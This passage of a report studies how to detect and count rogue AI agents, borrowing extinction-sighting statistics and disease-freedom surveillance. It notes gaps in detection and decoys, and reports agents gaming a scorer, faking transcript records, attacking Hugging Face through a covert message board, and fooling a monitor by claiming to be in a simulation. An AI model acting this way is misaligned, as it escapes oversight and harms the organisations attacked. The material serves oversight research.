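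The detector misses agents whose connections it can't identify. It missed one that reached its model through an unlisted relay (a server that passes requests on), one inside a virtual Linux system, and one that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. Several model providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to look up these providers' names in a temporary list that Windows keeps. In one experiment, twelve agents stayed connected for six minutes, but the detector could not identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent.

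Intermittent work also lowers the detection probability. Canale and Soulis scanned 40 times at random moments for an artificial agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The agent was connected during 18 scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40, or 38% (95% confidence interval 23% to 54%). If a company had 100 such agents, one scan would report about 38. Dividing 38 by the detection probability would give about 100, but using the ends of the confidence interval would give anything from 70 to 165, and real agents would not all have the same timing.

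The agent in that test was working the whole time. If it worked for only ten minutes a day, an hourly scan would fall within those minutes about one day in six, and the chance of finding it on any given day would be about 6%. Over 30 days the chance would rise to about 86%, if the agent stayed on the same machine. The detector would miss a rogue agent on a television box or a rented server because it would not scan those machines.

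### Reports from people

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects users' publicly posted conversations with AI systems. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it examined more than 183,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while avoiding human oversight. In one of them, an AI model kept up a deception for months. There were 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first.

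One AI system could account for several of the 698 incidents, and one incident could involve several systems, so the figure is not a count of systems. Reports can also rise because more people are using agents and posting about them, so the rise does not give a growth rate for the population. More importantly, these transcripts come from systems that somebody was using, and a rogue agent that works for nobody has no user to post its conversations. Bollinger and colleagues say that the incidents are not evidence of AI systems operating autonomously in the wild.

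Incident databases can include reports from people who deal with an agent without running it, such as the owner of a website that it attacks. For an agent on local hardware, such a report may be the only outside record. But the person has to notice the agent, understand what it is and decide to report it. No government or company has committed to investigating these reports.

The reports also need checking. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used AI agents to collect 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and compare each with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting details such as a date, number or model name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television programme to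 an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error.

A catalogue like this helps show what goes wrong with agents, but it is a poor list of rogue ones. Of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agents were doing what their users had asked and overlooked a hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

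### Decoys for agents

A honeypot needs no user or witness, but its operator has to tell AI agents from ordinary attack scripts. Symantec could do this because the attack tool sent its full instructions, which an agent with its own model would have no reason to do. The operator could instead plant a sentence asking the visitor to return a particular word, which a program run by a language model might do but a fixed script would not. This test would miss agents that ignore planted instructions, and could mistake a person who pastes text into a chatbot for an agent.

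Speed and working hours are weaker clues, because an agent can slow down and take breaks. One Arcadia interviewee suggested a library of agents' habits, such as a preference for certain domain names or misplaced emojis in status messages, which might also help investigators match sightings of the same agent. But another said agents increasingly write new infrastructure for each job, which would leave no shared signature to match.

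*We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, an essay written when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's newest model, argues that laboratory tests are not enough because they cannot show whether an agent is already loose. It proposes decoys that offer things a runaway agent would want but most businesses would not, such as computing power sold without identity checks. Some decoys would be obvious and others well disguised. If agents visited only the obvious ones, the agents at large would probably still be unsophisticated. Visits to the best-disguised ones would be a serious warning.

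The essay also recommends setting up the decoys while rogue agents are rare, to establish a baseline. This is good advice because exposed services attract a lot of unrelated automated traffic, as Symantec's decoy did. A baseline would show whether visits from agents were increasing, but not how many agents there were, since nobody knows what share of them would ever visit a decoy.

The essay raises the main objection, that a very capable system would recognise the traps or not need what they offered. It replies that less capable agents will probably come first and are worth catching, and that more capable ones would waste effort because they suspected traps. Commenters added that public discussion of honeypots might become training data for the systems the honeypots are meant to catch.

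Agents have already used published information about their own tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had read the paper describing the test, concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, and spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not switched on that check, but agents that suspected a honeypot could study its published design in the same way.

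The objection does not weaken the case for using decoys as alarms, because the agents they catch are real. The objection matters more when decoys catch nothing, since agents that recognised every decoy would never appear in the records.

### Searching a laboratory's own logs

The most complete counts so far come from AI companies' internal records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had meant to run the tests offline, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. To find the incidents, AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of a model's actions and reasoning. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

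Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from its red team (staff who look for dangerous abilities), other evaluations and training. It first screened them for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

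Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small number. A search that missed a third of all serious incidents would still find all four about one time in five. All four also came from tests built by one outside partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an incident nobody has found. Anthropic also tested different monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It reported that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

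The result applies to a defined set of records. Anthropic's list of those records does not mention customers' use of Claude, where an agent running on a stolen key would appear.

Counting the agents in the Hugging Face attack was harder. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test, each in its own closed environment. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store that all the agents could reach, and it became a message board. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days.

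Each agent's run produced one transcript, so METR could count agents by counting transcripts. OpenAI searched the transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location and found 1,196 that mentioned it, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This agrees with METR's figure of roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

The figure of about 700 attackers depended more on judgement. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and mark agents that had attacked Hugging Face or taken steps towards an attack, so an agent that only searched the web for exposed Hugging Face passwords would count. METR could check only part of this work by hand, and it warned that its AI analysts had made errors that people did not catch for some time.

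Both figures are totals over several days. METR found 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

METR also checked whether its set was missing any agents by trying to trace 100 randomly drawn messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. It found the exact action behind 93 messages, attributed another six to agents in the set, and could not trace the last one. This result is still compatible with about 5% of the board's messages coming from agents outside the set. Because the check samples messages, it could also miss a few agents that wrote very little.

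An earlier version of this check had shown that METR's first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of intrusion, and these accounted for only about 30% of the activity. If every agent had been equally active, the total would have been about 950 (285 / 0.3), which is about a fifth below the later figure. This estimate may be too low because agents with signs of intrusion wrote more messages than the rest. METR did not need the estimate, because OpenAI could search for every transcript that mentioned the board.

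OpenAI could do that because it had started the agents, recorded their runs and owned the server that held the board. An outside observer could have counted only network connections. Many of the agents could have appeared to come from the same place because they had shared tools for reaching the internet through a hijacked cloud sandbox.

Agents could tamper with some of OpenAI's own records. They faked command results in at least 96 transcripts, though METR found only small, obvious tests. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had administrator access to the computers running the software store. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages but cannot rule it out. An agent running on its own machine could alter or delete all of its logs, and no company would have a list of runs to compare them with.

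## When does a long gap in sightings mean extinction?

Investigators without a list of runs may have only the dates on which somebody noticed a rogue agent. If the sightings stopped, they would have to decide whether the population had died out or had gone unseen. Biologists face the same question about rare species, because hardly anyone witnesses the death of a species' last member. For years they relied on fixed rules, such as treating a species as extinct after 50 years without a sighting. Smith and Solow (2011), in *Missing and presumed lost*, warn against such rules with the example of the coelacanth, a fish nobody had recorded alive until a specimen turned up in 1938.

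### A test based on the sighting record

Andrew Solow, a statistician at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, published a test in 1993 in which the necessary wait depends on how often people used to see the species. Suppose that observers watch from time 0 to time T and record n sightings, the last of them at time t. If the species still exists and sightings come at a constant average rate, each sighting is equally likely to fall at any moment in the period. One sighting then has a chance of t/T of falling no later than time t, and the chance that all n do so is

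p = (t/T)^n

A small p means that the gap would be surprising if the species still existed. With ten sightings, the last on day 40, p is about 0.11 on day 50 and 0.017 on day 60. It falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 on day 54. If there were only three sightings, the last also on day 40, p would not reach 0.05 until day 109, and with a single sighting on day 40 it would not do so until day 800. With no sightings, p is always 1. The test therefore cannot yet show anything about rogue AI populations, because nobody has a confirmed sighting of one.

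Smith and Solow apply the formula to the Caribbean monk seal, which people saw in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They measure time from the first sighting, which leaves four later sightings to count. By 2011, p was (37/96)^4, or 0.022, and they conclude that the seal is extinct.

### Why the prior matters

The number p is the chance of such a gap if the species exists. It is not the chance that the species exists given the gap, which is what most people want to know. To get that, an investigator has to start with a prior, the probability that the species still exists before taking the sighting record into account. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues, in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, a 2024 review of these methods, give Solow's formula for updating it:

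B = (n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n−1) − 1)

B, the Bayes factor, compares how well two explanations predict the sighting record. One is that the species still exists, and the other is that it died out during the period, with every moment equally likely. Multiplying the prior odds of survival by B gives the updated odds. For the ten sightings above, B is 1.4 on day 50, 0.24 on day 60 and 0.018 on day 80. The last three columns of the table show the chance that the species still exists for three priors.

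| Day | p | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 13% | 58% | 93% |
| 60 | 0.017 | 3% | 19% | 68% |
| 80 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 2% | 14% |

On day 50 the record slightly favours survival despite the gap, because an extinction before day 40 would have prevented the last sighting. On day 60 an investigator using the test could reject survival, but someone who began with a 90% prior on survival should still think the species probably exists. The two would agree after a long enough wait. Until then the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody has a record of past rogue AI populations to base one on.

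### When a species dwindles first

Both formulas assume a constant rate of sightings until extinction. This suits a small, stable population that dies out suddenly. But many species decline for years beforehand, and their sightings become rarer, so a long gap near the end is less surprising.

Solow (1993), in *Inferring extinction in a declining population*, therefore let the sighting rate fall exponentially. He tested this on the black-footed ferret in Wyoming, which had confirmed sightings in 28 months between January 1972 and December 1990, the last in September 1984. The constant-rate formula would give a p of about 1 in 80,000, but the new test gave 0.050, or 1 in 20. For the monk seal, allowing for a decline raises p from 0.022 to 0.17, although Smith and Solow see no evidence in the record that its sighting rate fell before 1952.

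A steep decline can make an extinction very hard to establish from sightings alone. Solow simulated species with 20 sightings and continued the record after extinction for as long as it had run before. The test detected the extinction in 85% of cases when the sighting rate had fallen by 39% by the time the species died out, but in only 32% when the rate had fallen by 86%. He called it a paradox that extinction is easier to detect in a common species than in a rare one.

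The dodo declined in this way. David Roberts and Solow used its ten latest confirmed sightings, which ran from 1598 to 1662, with 24 years between the last two. Their method doesn't assume a particular pattern of decline, because the last few sightings in a long record tend to be spaced in roughly the same way whatever came before. In 2003 they estimated that the dodo went extinct around 1690, nearly 30 years after the last sighting. The 95% interval ran from 1669 to 1797, because a bird seen so rarely could have survived unseen for a long time.

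### Sightings that may be false

Other documents suggest that dodos survived after 1662. National Geographic's *The dodo is dead, long live the dodo* describes a report of dodos killed for the governor of Mauritius in 1673, and notes by his successor that mention living dodos at least twelve times between 1685 and 1688. Some historians think the successor meant the red rail, another extinct bird. The ornithologist Anthony Cheke, quoted in Live Science's *Dodo Tales*, regards the 1662 sighting as the last reliable one because he thinks later reports used the name for another species. Mlikovsky (2004) argues that dodos died out much earlier, in the early 1630s. These dates differ by more than half a century, mainly because the writers accept different reports.

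The ivory-billed woodpecker has caused a longer dispute. This large bird lived in the swamp forests of the southeastern United States, and its last widely accepted sighting was in 1944. In 2005 a group of ornithologists announced that the species had survived in Arkansas. Their best physical evidence was a few seconds of blurred video, shot the year before, of a large woodpecker flying away from the camera. They argued that the white on its wings ruled out the pileated woodpecker, a common bird that looks similar. Other ornithologists studied the video and concluded that it showed a pileated woodpecker. *The World's Rediscovered Species* (Scheffers, Yong and colleagues, 2011) listed the ivory-billed woodpecker as possibly rediscovered but noted that nobody had confirmed a sighting since.

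One doubtful report can decide the result of Solow's test. Suppose somebody reports the species on day 55, after the ten sightings in the earlier example. If the report is true, p on day 60 is 0.38, and there is no reason to think the species extinct. If it is false, p is 0.017. Giving the report, say, a 50% chance of being true does not settle the matter, because that chance depends partly on whether the species still existed on day 55, which is what the test is supposed to determine. McCrea and colleagues warn against using such probabilities on their own for this reason.

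Some statistical models treat certain sightings, such as museum specimens and clear photographs, separately from uncertain ones. Uncertain reports can be true or false before an extinction but only false after it, so a drop in their rate could mark the extinction. But the modeller has to decide whether certain sightings and true uncertain ones come from a single process, with one rate, or from two. According to McCrea and colleagues, Solow and a co-author tried both assumptions on the woodpecker's record and reached different conclusions about its extinction. A later study also got different answers from two models and found that each was sensitive to particular sightings. The record cannot show which model is right. Another study found that asking experts to rate each sighting's reliability helped little, and that simply dividing sightings into certain and uncertain was more useful.

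Many reported sightings of rogue AI would probably be uncertain. Symantec's researchers had an agent's full instructions, which are closer to a specimen than to a blurred video, but a report that some network traffic "looked like an AI" is much weaker evidence. False reports could also continue at a steady rate after the last agent had gone, because people would still mistake ordinary attack scripts for agents.

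### How often missing species turn up

Scheffers and colleagues searched about 5,000 articles and websites for rediscovered amphibians, birds and mammals, and counted 351 species rediscovered over 122 years. These species had gone unseen for 61 years on average, with a range from 3 to 331, so the old 50-year rule would have wrongly classed many of them as extinct. People had considered 106 of them extinct, though often informally rather than by official declaration. Another 153 were known only from the specimens biologists had used to describe them, which suggests that nobody had looked very hard.

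These figures leave out the species that stayed missing, so they do not show how often an inference of extinction is wrong. In *What factors influence the rediscovery of lost tetrapod species?* (2024), Lindken, Anderson and colleagues compiled a database of both missing and rediscovered species, including reptiles. Mongabay's *We're losing species faster than we can find them, study shows* (2024) counts 856 species still lost, meaning unseen for at least ten years, and 424 rediscovered since 1800, so about one in three lost species has been found again. Australian Geographic's *A third of ‘extinct’ mammals are alive* reports that Diana Fisher and Simon Blomberg found a similar share among mammals that biologists had thought possibly extinct.

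The share of species wrongly believed extinct is far lower if the total includes those that died out long ago. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* lists 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years (the match with the number of rediscoveries is a coincidence) and four others, or about 1%, that people wrongly believed extinct after 1500. One in three is the more relevant figure for deciding whether to stop a search, because it describes species that people had seen in modern times and then lost track of.

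How strongly a long gap in sightings suggests extinction depends partly on what caused the decline. Fisher and Blomberg's *Correlates of rediscovery and the detectability of extinction in mammals* (2011) found that biologists were much more likely to misclassify a species as extinct if it had declined from habitat loss than from hunting, disease or introduced predators. This did not hold for species with very small ranges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Biologists should study patterns of extinction to find and protect missing species* (2010), they expect the most rediscoveries among mammals that disappeared in the twentieth century and had fairly large ranges threatened by habitat loss.

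Fisher and Blomberg found that missing mammals were rarely rediscovered after one or two searches but often after three to six. Further searches did not improve the odds, presumably because a species that six expeditions have missed is often extinct. Body size made no difference in their study. In *Extinct or still out there?* (2017), Lee, Fisher and colleagues modelled extinction and rediscovery separately for 99 missing mammals and found that size did matter. Oxford Mathematics explains that large animals are easier to find both for hunters and for biologists looking for survivors, so the two effects can hide each other.

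Lindken and colleagues also found that large species were more likely to reappear. Small, nocturnal and burrowing animals, and those in places that are hard to survey, such as wetlands, may survive undetected. A gap is therefore stronger evidence of extinction for the thylacine, a dog-sized marsupial that many people have looked for, than for an obscure lizard. Scientific American's *Which Lost Species May be Found Again?* lists the thylacine among more than 200 lost species that have probably died out, because thorough searches have failed to find them. But even a planned search can miss a surviving species. Systematic surveys in 2005 and 2006 failed to find a snail last recorded in the Seychelles in 1997, according to *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach*, and it reappeared in 2014.

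### The cost of declaring extinction too early

In 2021 the US Fish and Wildlife Service proposed removing the ivory-billed woodpecker and 22 other species from the endangered list because it considered them extinct. In October 2023 it removed 21 of them but postponed a decision on the woodpecker to review the evidence further.

Removing a species from the list ends its legal protection and makes it harder to justify paying for searches. With fewer people looking, there are fewer sightings, which appear to confirm the decision. A mistake could be serious because rediscovered species are usually still in danger. Of those for which Scheffers and colleagues had enough data, 92% of the amphibians and 86% of the birds and mammals were threatened with extinction.

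Waiting too long to declare a species extinct also has a cost, since the money spent looking for it could have protected another. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, calls a species extinct only when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Few records can meet that standard, so the organization added a category for critically endangered species that are possibly extinct. A body that monitored rogue AI could use a similar status to continue the search without claiming that agents survived. Declaring the agents gone too early might lead companies to switch off their decoys and stop exchanging reports. The population could then grow unobserved and reappear after a long silence, as polio did in Nigeria in 2016.

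### A population under attack

Solow's tests treat sightings as chance events that do not affect the species. McCrea and colleagues point out that many sightings during an eradication campaign are trappings, each of which removes an animal from the population. Defenders who deleted every rogue agent they found would likewise shrink the population with each sighting. A fall in sightings might mean that they were succeeding, but it could also have two other causes.

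A long gap can occur because defenders search less. Suppose there have been ten sightings of rogue agents by day 40, and defenders then cut their searching by 90% because the threat seems to be over. If there are no more sightings by day 60, the constant-rate formula gives p = 0.017. But defenders searched only as much in those 20 days as in two earlier days, and if time is measured by effort, p is (40/42)^10, or 0.61. The gap is then no evidence of extinction. Defenders can easily make this correction if they record how much they search, but few people record the effort behind chance sightings.

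The other cause, that the survivors are the hardest members to see, is more difficult to correct. Suppose defenders have removed every conspicuous agent by day 40, leaving ten that each have a 1% chance of being noticed in a month. The chance of seeing none of them in the next 20 days is about 94%. Solow's formula would still give 0.017, because it assumes the remaining agents are as easy to find as the earlier ones, and defenders could not tell from the sighting dates that this had changed.

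A population may be growing even while it is under attack. Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, examined this possibility for the red fox in Tasmania, where the authorities began an eradication programme after reports that somebody had introduced foxes. Much of the evidence was disputed, so Caley and Barry used only four carcasses, found between 2001 and 2006. Nobody found another from 2007 to 2012.

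Their first model assumed that the chance of finding a carcass and the chance of the population dying out each stayed constant from year to year. Their second let the population grow or shrink and made both chances depend on its size. They ran each model with two possible dates for the foxes' arrival.

| Model | Chance of survival into 2013, if foxes arrived in 2001 | If they arrived in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
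| Constant population | 6.2% | 13.9% |
| Population may grow or shrink | 26.9% | 40.7% |

The second model is more realistic, but four carcasses are too few to show how the population was changing, so its results depend considerably on its starting assumptions. Caley and Barry recommend using it to test how sensitive a conclusion is, not to replace the first model. On the same data, Solow's test would have rejected survival by the end of 2012. With a 50% prior, his Bayesian formula gave the foxes about a 30% chance of survival.

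These differences matter when deciding whether to pay for another year of searching. Suppose that a year's search has an even chance of finding any surviving foxes, and that finding them prevents all the damage they would do. If the chance of survival is 6.2%, the search is worth paying for only if the damage would cost more than about 32 times as much as the search. At 26.9%, the damage would have to cost only about seven times as much. Rogue agents that copied themselves could multiply much faster than foxes, which would make stopping too soon more damaging. They could also return after every active agent was gone if someone restarted a saved copy, but all of these models treat extinction as permanent.

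## How much searching supports a claim that none are left?

Most sightings of a rare species happen by chance, but in a planned search the investigators decide how many places to check and can record each one. If they find nothing, they can calculate how often a search of that size would have missed a population of a given size. Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on this problem for about forty years, partly because a country that can show its cattle are free of a disease can sell them abroad more easily.

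### Choosing a number to rule out

Proving that a herd or country is free of infection would take a perfect test of every animal (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). No test is perfect and nobody can examine every animal at once, so vets test a sample. They choose a design prevalence, the infection rate that the survey is built to detect if it exists. They assume the disease is present at that rate until the survey makes the assumption hard to believe.

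Let p be the design prevalence, n the number of animals tested, and s the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects an infected animal. A randomly chosen animal has a chance p × s of being infected and testing positive, so the chance that all n tests miss the infection is

(1 − p × s)^n

If 1% of animals are infected and the test is perfect, 100 tests miss the infection 37% of the time and 300 tests miss it 5% of the time. If the test catches only half of infected animals, 300 tests miss it 22% of the time.

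A survey that checks n machines with a perfect test has a 5% chance of finding nothing when the infection rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 operations without one, the true rate could still be about 3%.

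The limit of 3/n is easy to mistake for an estimate. If 300 randomly chosen herds out of 50,000 test negative, up to about 500 could still be infected, but the true number may well be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. A supposedly neutral prior does not solve the problem, because there are several to choose from. After 300 negative tests, one common choice gives an expected infection rate of 1 in 302 and another gives 1 in 602. The paper argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and recommends putting everything already known into the prior.

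### Twenty billion machines

Suppose 20 billion devices are connected to the internet and investigators want to rule out that 100 or more of them are running rogue agents. The design prevalence is then 1 in 200 million, so by the rule of three they need about 600 million random checks. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one infected device.

| Infected devices | Checks with a perfect test | Checks with a test that catches half |
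|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 6 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
| 10 | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 | 19 billion | Not possible with one check each |

The rule of three stops working in the last two rows, where the sample is a large share of all the devices. With a perfect test, the chance of finding a single infected device equals the share of devices checked, so 95% confidence requires checking 95% of them. With a test that detects half of infections, checking every device gives only a 50% chance. Five complete rounds would raise that to 97%, but only if the test misses the agent by chance, since more rounds would not find an agent that the test cannot detect at all.

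A modest survey can therefore rule out a large population, but ruling out the last few members takes a nearly complete one. False alarms add more work. The formula ignores them because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm or dismiss it, which is practical when there are few positives. If a test for rogue agents gave one false alarm in 10,000 checks, 600 million checks would produce 60,000 of them.

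### Why 1% can be enough

The World Organisation for Animal Health, then known as OIE, set a standard for showing that a country was free of rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle and buffalo. The standard, described in *Surveillance for Rinderpest* (2007), was a 95% chance each year of detecting the virus if it was in 1% of herds and in 5% of the animals within those herds. As the rule of three predicts, this typically meant examining 300 herds in each stratum, a group of livestock kept in a similar way. A country could test fewer animals per herd if it examined more herds. For example, a test of 30 animals from a large infected herd has a 79% chance of including at least one infected animal, so the country would need about 380 herds instead of 300.

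Even if a survey like this finds no infection, many herds could still be infected. Vets accept this because rinderpest spreads, so they can choose a design prevalence low enough that the disease would have reached at least that level if it were present. Their test also detects past infections, because recovered animals carry antibodies. Vaccination and a mother's first milk leave antibodies too, so the survey covers only animals more than a year old that were born after vaccination stopped. If one of them tests positive, the virus may have been circulating recently.

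This reasoning would suit a computer worm that spreads as fast as it can. Investigators could treat each network as a herd and check a few machines on each. The Toronto worm spread to about 62% of the machines on its network in a week, so checking three of them at random would have found it about 95% of the time. But it did not try to hide. An agent that occupied one machine per network and then stopped copying itself, or a saved copy that nobody had started, would stay below any design prevalence that inspectors could realistically test for.

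### Looking where infection is likelier

Random sampling wastes effort if some places are more likely to be infected than others. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling to substantiate freedom from disease* describes Swiss surveys for two cattle diseases. The surveys used a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds and directed sampling to farms with risk factors such as frequent animal movements, to keep the sample as small as possible.

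At that prevalence, a random survey needs to test about 1,500 herds for a 95% chance of finding an infected one. If the 10% of farms nearest the border were five times as likely to be infected as the others, testing about 420 of them would give the same chance. But if border farms were no more at risk than the rest, those 420 tests would have only a 57% chance.

The saving could be far greater for rogue AI that runs its own large model, because only some machines can hold one. If the 100 infected devices were all among 10 million servers with suitable graphics processors, about 300,000 checks would be enough, instead of 600 million. But inspectors who checked only those servers would miss infected small devices that sent their queries to a model elsewhere.

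### Scenario trees

Most evidence about animal disease comes from sources other than random surveys, such as farmers calling vets about sick animals and slaughterhouses inspecting carcasses. Before 2007, officials could calculate what a representative survey showed but had to judge other evidence qualitatively. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, proposed a way to quantify both kinds of evidence. For each kind of surveillance, the analyst draws a tree of the steps by which an infected animal or farm would be detected and gives each step a probability.

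Take an invented country with 5,000 farms and a design prevalence of 0.2%. If a farm is infected, suppose that the farmer notices signs half the time, calls a vet in 40% of those cases, and the vet takes a sample half the time, which the laboratory correctly identifies 90% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance that an infected farm comes to light. That is low, but the system covers every farm, so its chance of detecting at least one infected farm is

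1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.09)^5000 = 59%

A random survey of 400 farms with the same laboratory test has a 51% chance of detecting the disease. If the two methods work independently, together they have about an 80% chance.

The result is only as accurate as the probabilities on the branches, and some of these can change quickly. *Strategies for the Global Eradication of Peste des Petits Ruminants* (Cameron, 2019), which concerns a related disease of sheep and goats, describes a programme in Cameroon that paid field officers to send monthly disease reports. When the payments stopped, the share of reports received fell from almost 90% to zero. After that, an absence of reported cases was no evidence that the disease was gone. In the invented country, losing the farmers' reports would reduce the chance of detection from 80% to 51%.

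Experts often have to guess the detection probabilities, and surveillance results will not show if they guess too high. Meletis and colleagues note that a missed infection is compatible with any sensitivity below 100%. When a disease is absent, every result is a true negative or a false alarm, so the data contain no infected animals to check the estimate against.

### The probability of freedom

As with a gap in sightings, analysts need a prior to turn a search that found nothing into a probability of freedom, the chance that the disease is absent. If F is the probability of freedom before the search and S the chance that the search would detect the disease at the design prevalence or above, a search that finds nothing changes the probability to

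F / (F + (1 − F)(1 − S))

Starting at 50%, a year of surveillance with S = 80% gives 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%.

Before adding the next year's evidence, the method allows for the chance that the disease has come back from outside. If that chance is 5% a year, the probability that the disease is absent falls from 83% to 79%. Another year without a detection raises it to 95%.

| Year | Before the year's search | After finding nothing |
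|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 79% | 95% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 93% | 99% |

The probability then stays just below 99% however many years the searches continue, because each year's risk of reintroduction cancels what the search adds. If the searches stopped, it would fall to about 76% within five years. If the risk of reintroduction were 50% a year, the probability would settle at about 75% with the same annual searches. This matters for rogue AI because anyone can download an open-weight model and release a new agent. Meletis and colleagues consider the probability of reintroduction almost impossible to estimate from data even for cattle diseases, because there are too few similar cases.

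Wildlife managers face the same calculation when they decide whether to stop hunting an invasive species. *Application of techniques for the quantitative analysis of complex surveillance systems* (Cameron and Martin, 2011) extended the veterinary method to wildlife. Other researchers have used related models for feral pigs on Santa Cruz Island in California and foxes on Phillip Island in Australia.

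Regulators have stopped using the word "free" for some diseases. Classical scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period, and no test can detect it in a living animal. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, European Union law therefore replaced "free" with "negligible risk" in 2013. The new term more accurately describes what a search can establish.

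### How rinderpest was ruled out worldwide

The last confirmed outbreak of rinderpest was in 2001 in the Somali ecosystem, shared grazing land that includes parts of Somalia, Kenya and Ethiopia. The last vaccination was in 2006. The Pirbright Institute's *World Organisation for Animal Health (OIE) officially declares the eradication of rinderpest* (2011) reports that on 25 May 2011 the OIE declared the disease gone from all 198 countries and territories with susceptible animals.

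Those countries did not all search in the same way. According to the *Joint FAO/OIE Committee on Global Rinderpest Eradication Final Report* (2011), 86 countries entered the list in 2000 on their history alone. The OIE later applied the same approach to regions that had never had an outbreak, such as most of the Americas, or had eliminated the disease decades earlier. Other countries had to submit detailed evidence. Under the 2007 standard, recently infected countries needed two years of surveillance, including antibody surveys, and an end to vaccination.

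The hardest place to check was the Somali ecosystem, where herders move their cattle across borders and there was no reliable list of herds. Researchers used maps of predicted risk to decide where to look. According to *Risk mapping of Rinderpest sero-prevalence in Central and Southern Somalia*, later surveys found antibodies in the high-risk areas, but in a declining share of animals, as expected if the virus had died out. Cameron writes that scenario-tree methods helped demonstrate global freedom from rinderpest, but the report he cites covers only the Somali ecosystem. The worldwide finding combined the Somali calculation with national surveys and historical records, so it has no single worldwide probability.

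The joint committee concluded only that rinderpest had been eliminated "as a freely circulating viral disease", because laboratories in more than 20 countries still held material containing the virus. Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022) reported in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* that only 14 known institutions still kept any. Nobody could make a similar inventory of the copies of an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

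### What is missing for AI

Vets know roughly how well their tests work because they can try them on animals known to be infected. For African buffalo, the OIE found that no single antibody test was sensitive enough, but that two used together had a sensitivity close to 100%. The nearest equivalent for AI is a trial by Canale and Soulis, whose detector reported an artificial agent in 38% of scans on Windows machines. At that sensitivity, ruling out 100 infected devices among 20 billion would take about 1.6 billion checks, or 1.1 to 2.6 billion given the uncertainty in the 38%. But the researchers wrote that agent themselves, and a rogue one might be much harder to find.

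A random sample also needs a list to draw from, or a substitute for one. Where a country had no list of herds, the OIE let vets pick random points on a map and examine the nearest herd, provided the herds were spread evenly. Random internet addresses are a poor substitute for a list of machines, because so many machines are hidden behind routers.

The third requirement is permission to examine everything in the sample. Under the OIE standard, examination had to be compulsory for any sampled herd, but no inspector has that power over the world's computers. If the owners of 10% of machines refused, a perfect test of all the others would have a 90% chance of finding a single agent placed at random. The real chance would probably be lower, because a criminal running a rogue agent is more likely than most owners to refuse.

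A cloud company could meet all three requirements for its own servers. It has a list of the servers, can write inspection into its contracts, and can measure how well its test works by planting harmless agents and counting how many the test finds. If it planted 100 and found them all, then by the rule of three the test could still miss up to about 3% of similar agents, and it could miss a larger share of agents that hide better.

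## How did the WHO certify that smallpox was gone?

To certify that smallpox was gone, the World Health Organization (WHO) sent people to check whether each country's health workers would have noticed a case if there had been one. For rinderpest, by contrast, vets chose an infection rate to rule out and calculated how many herds to test.

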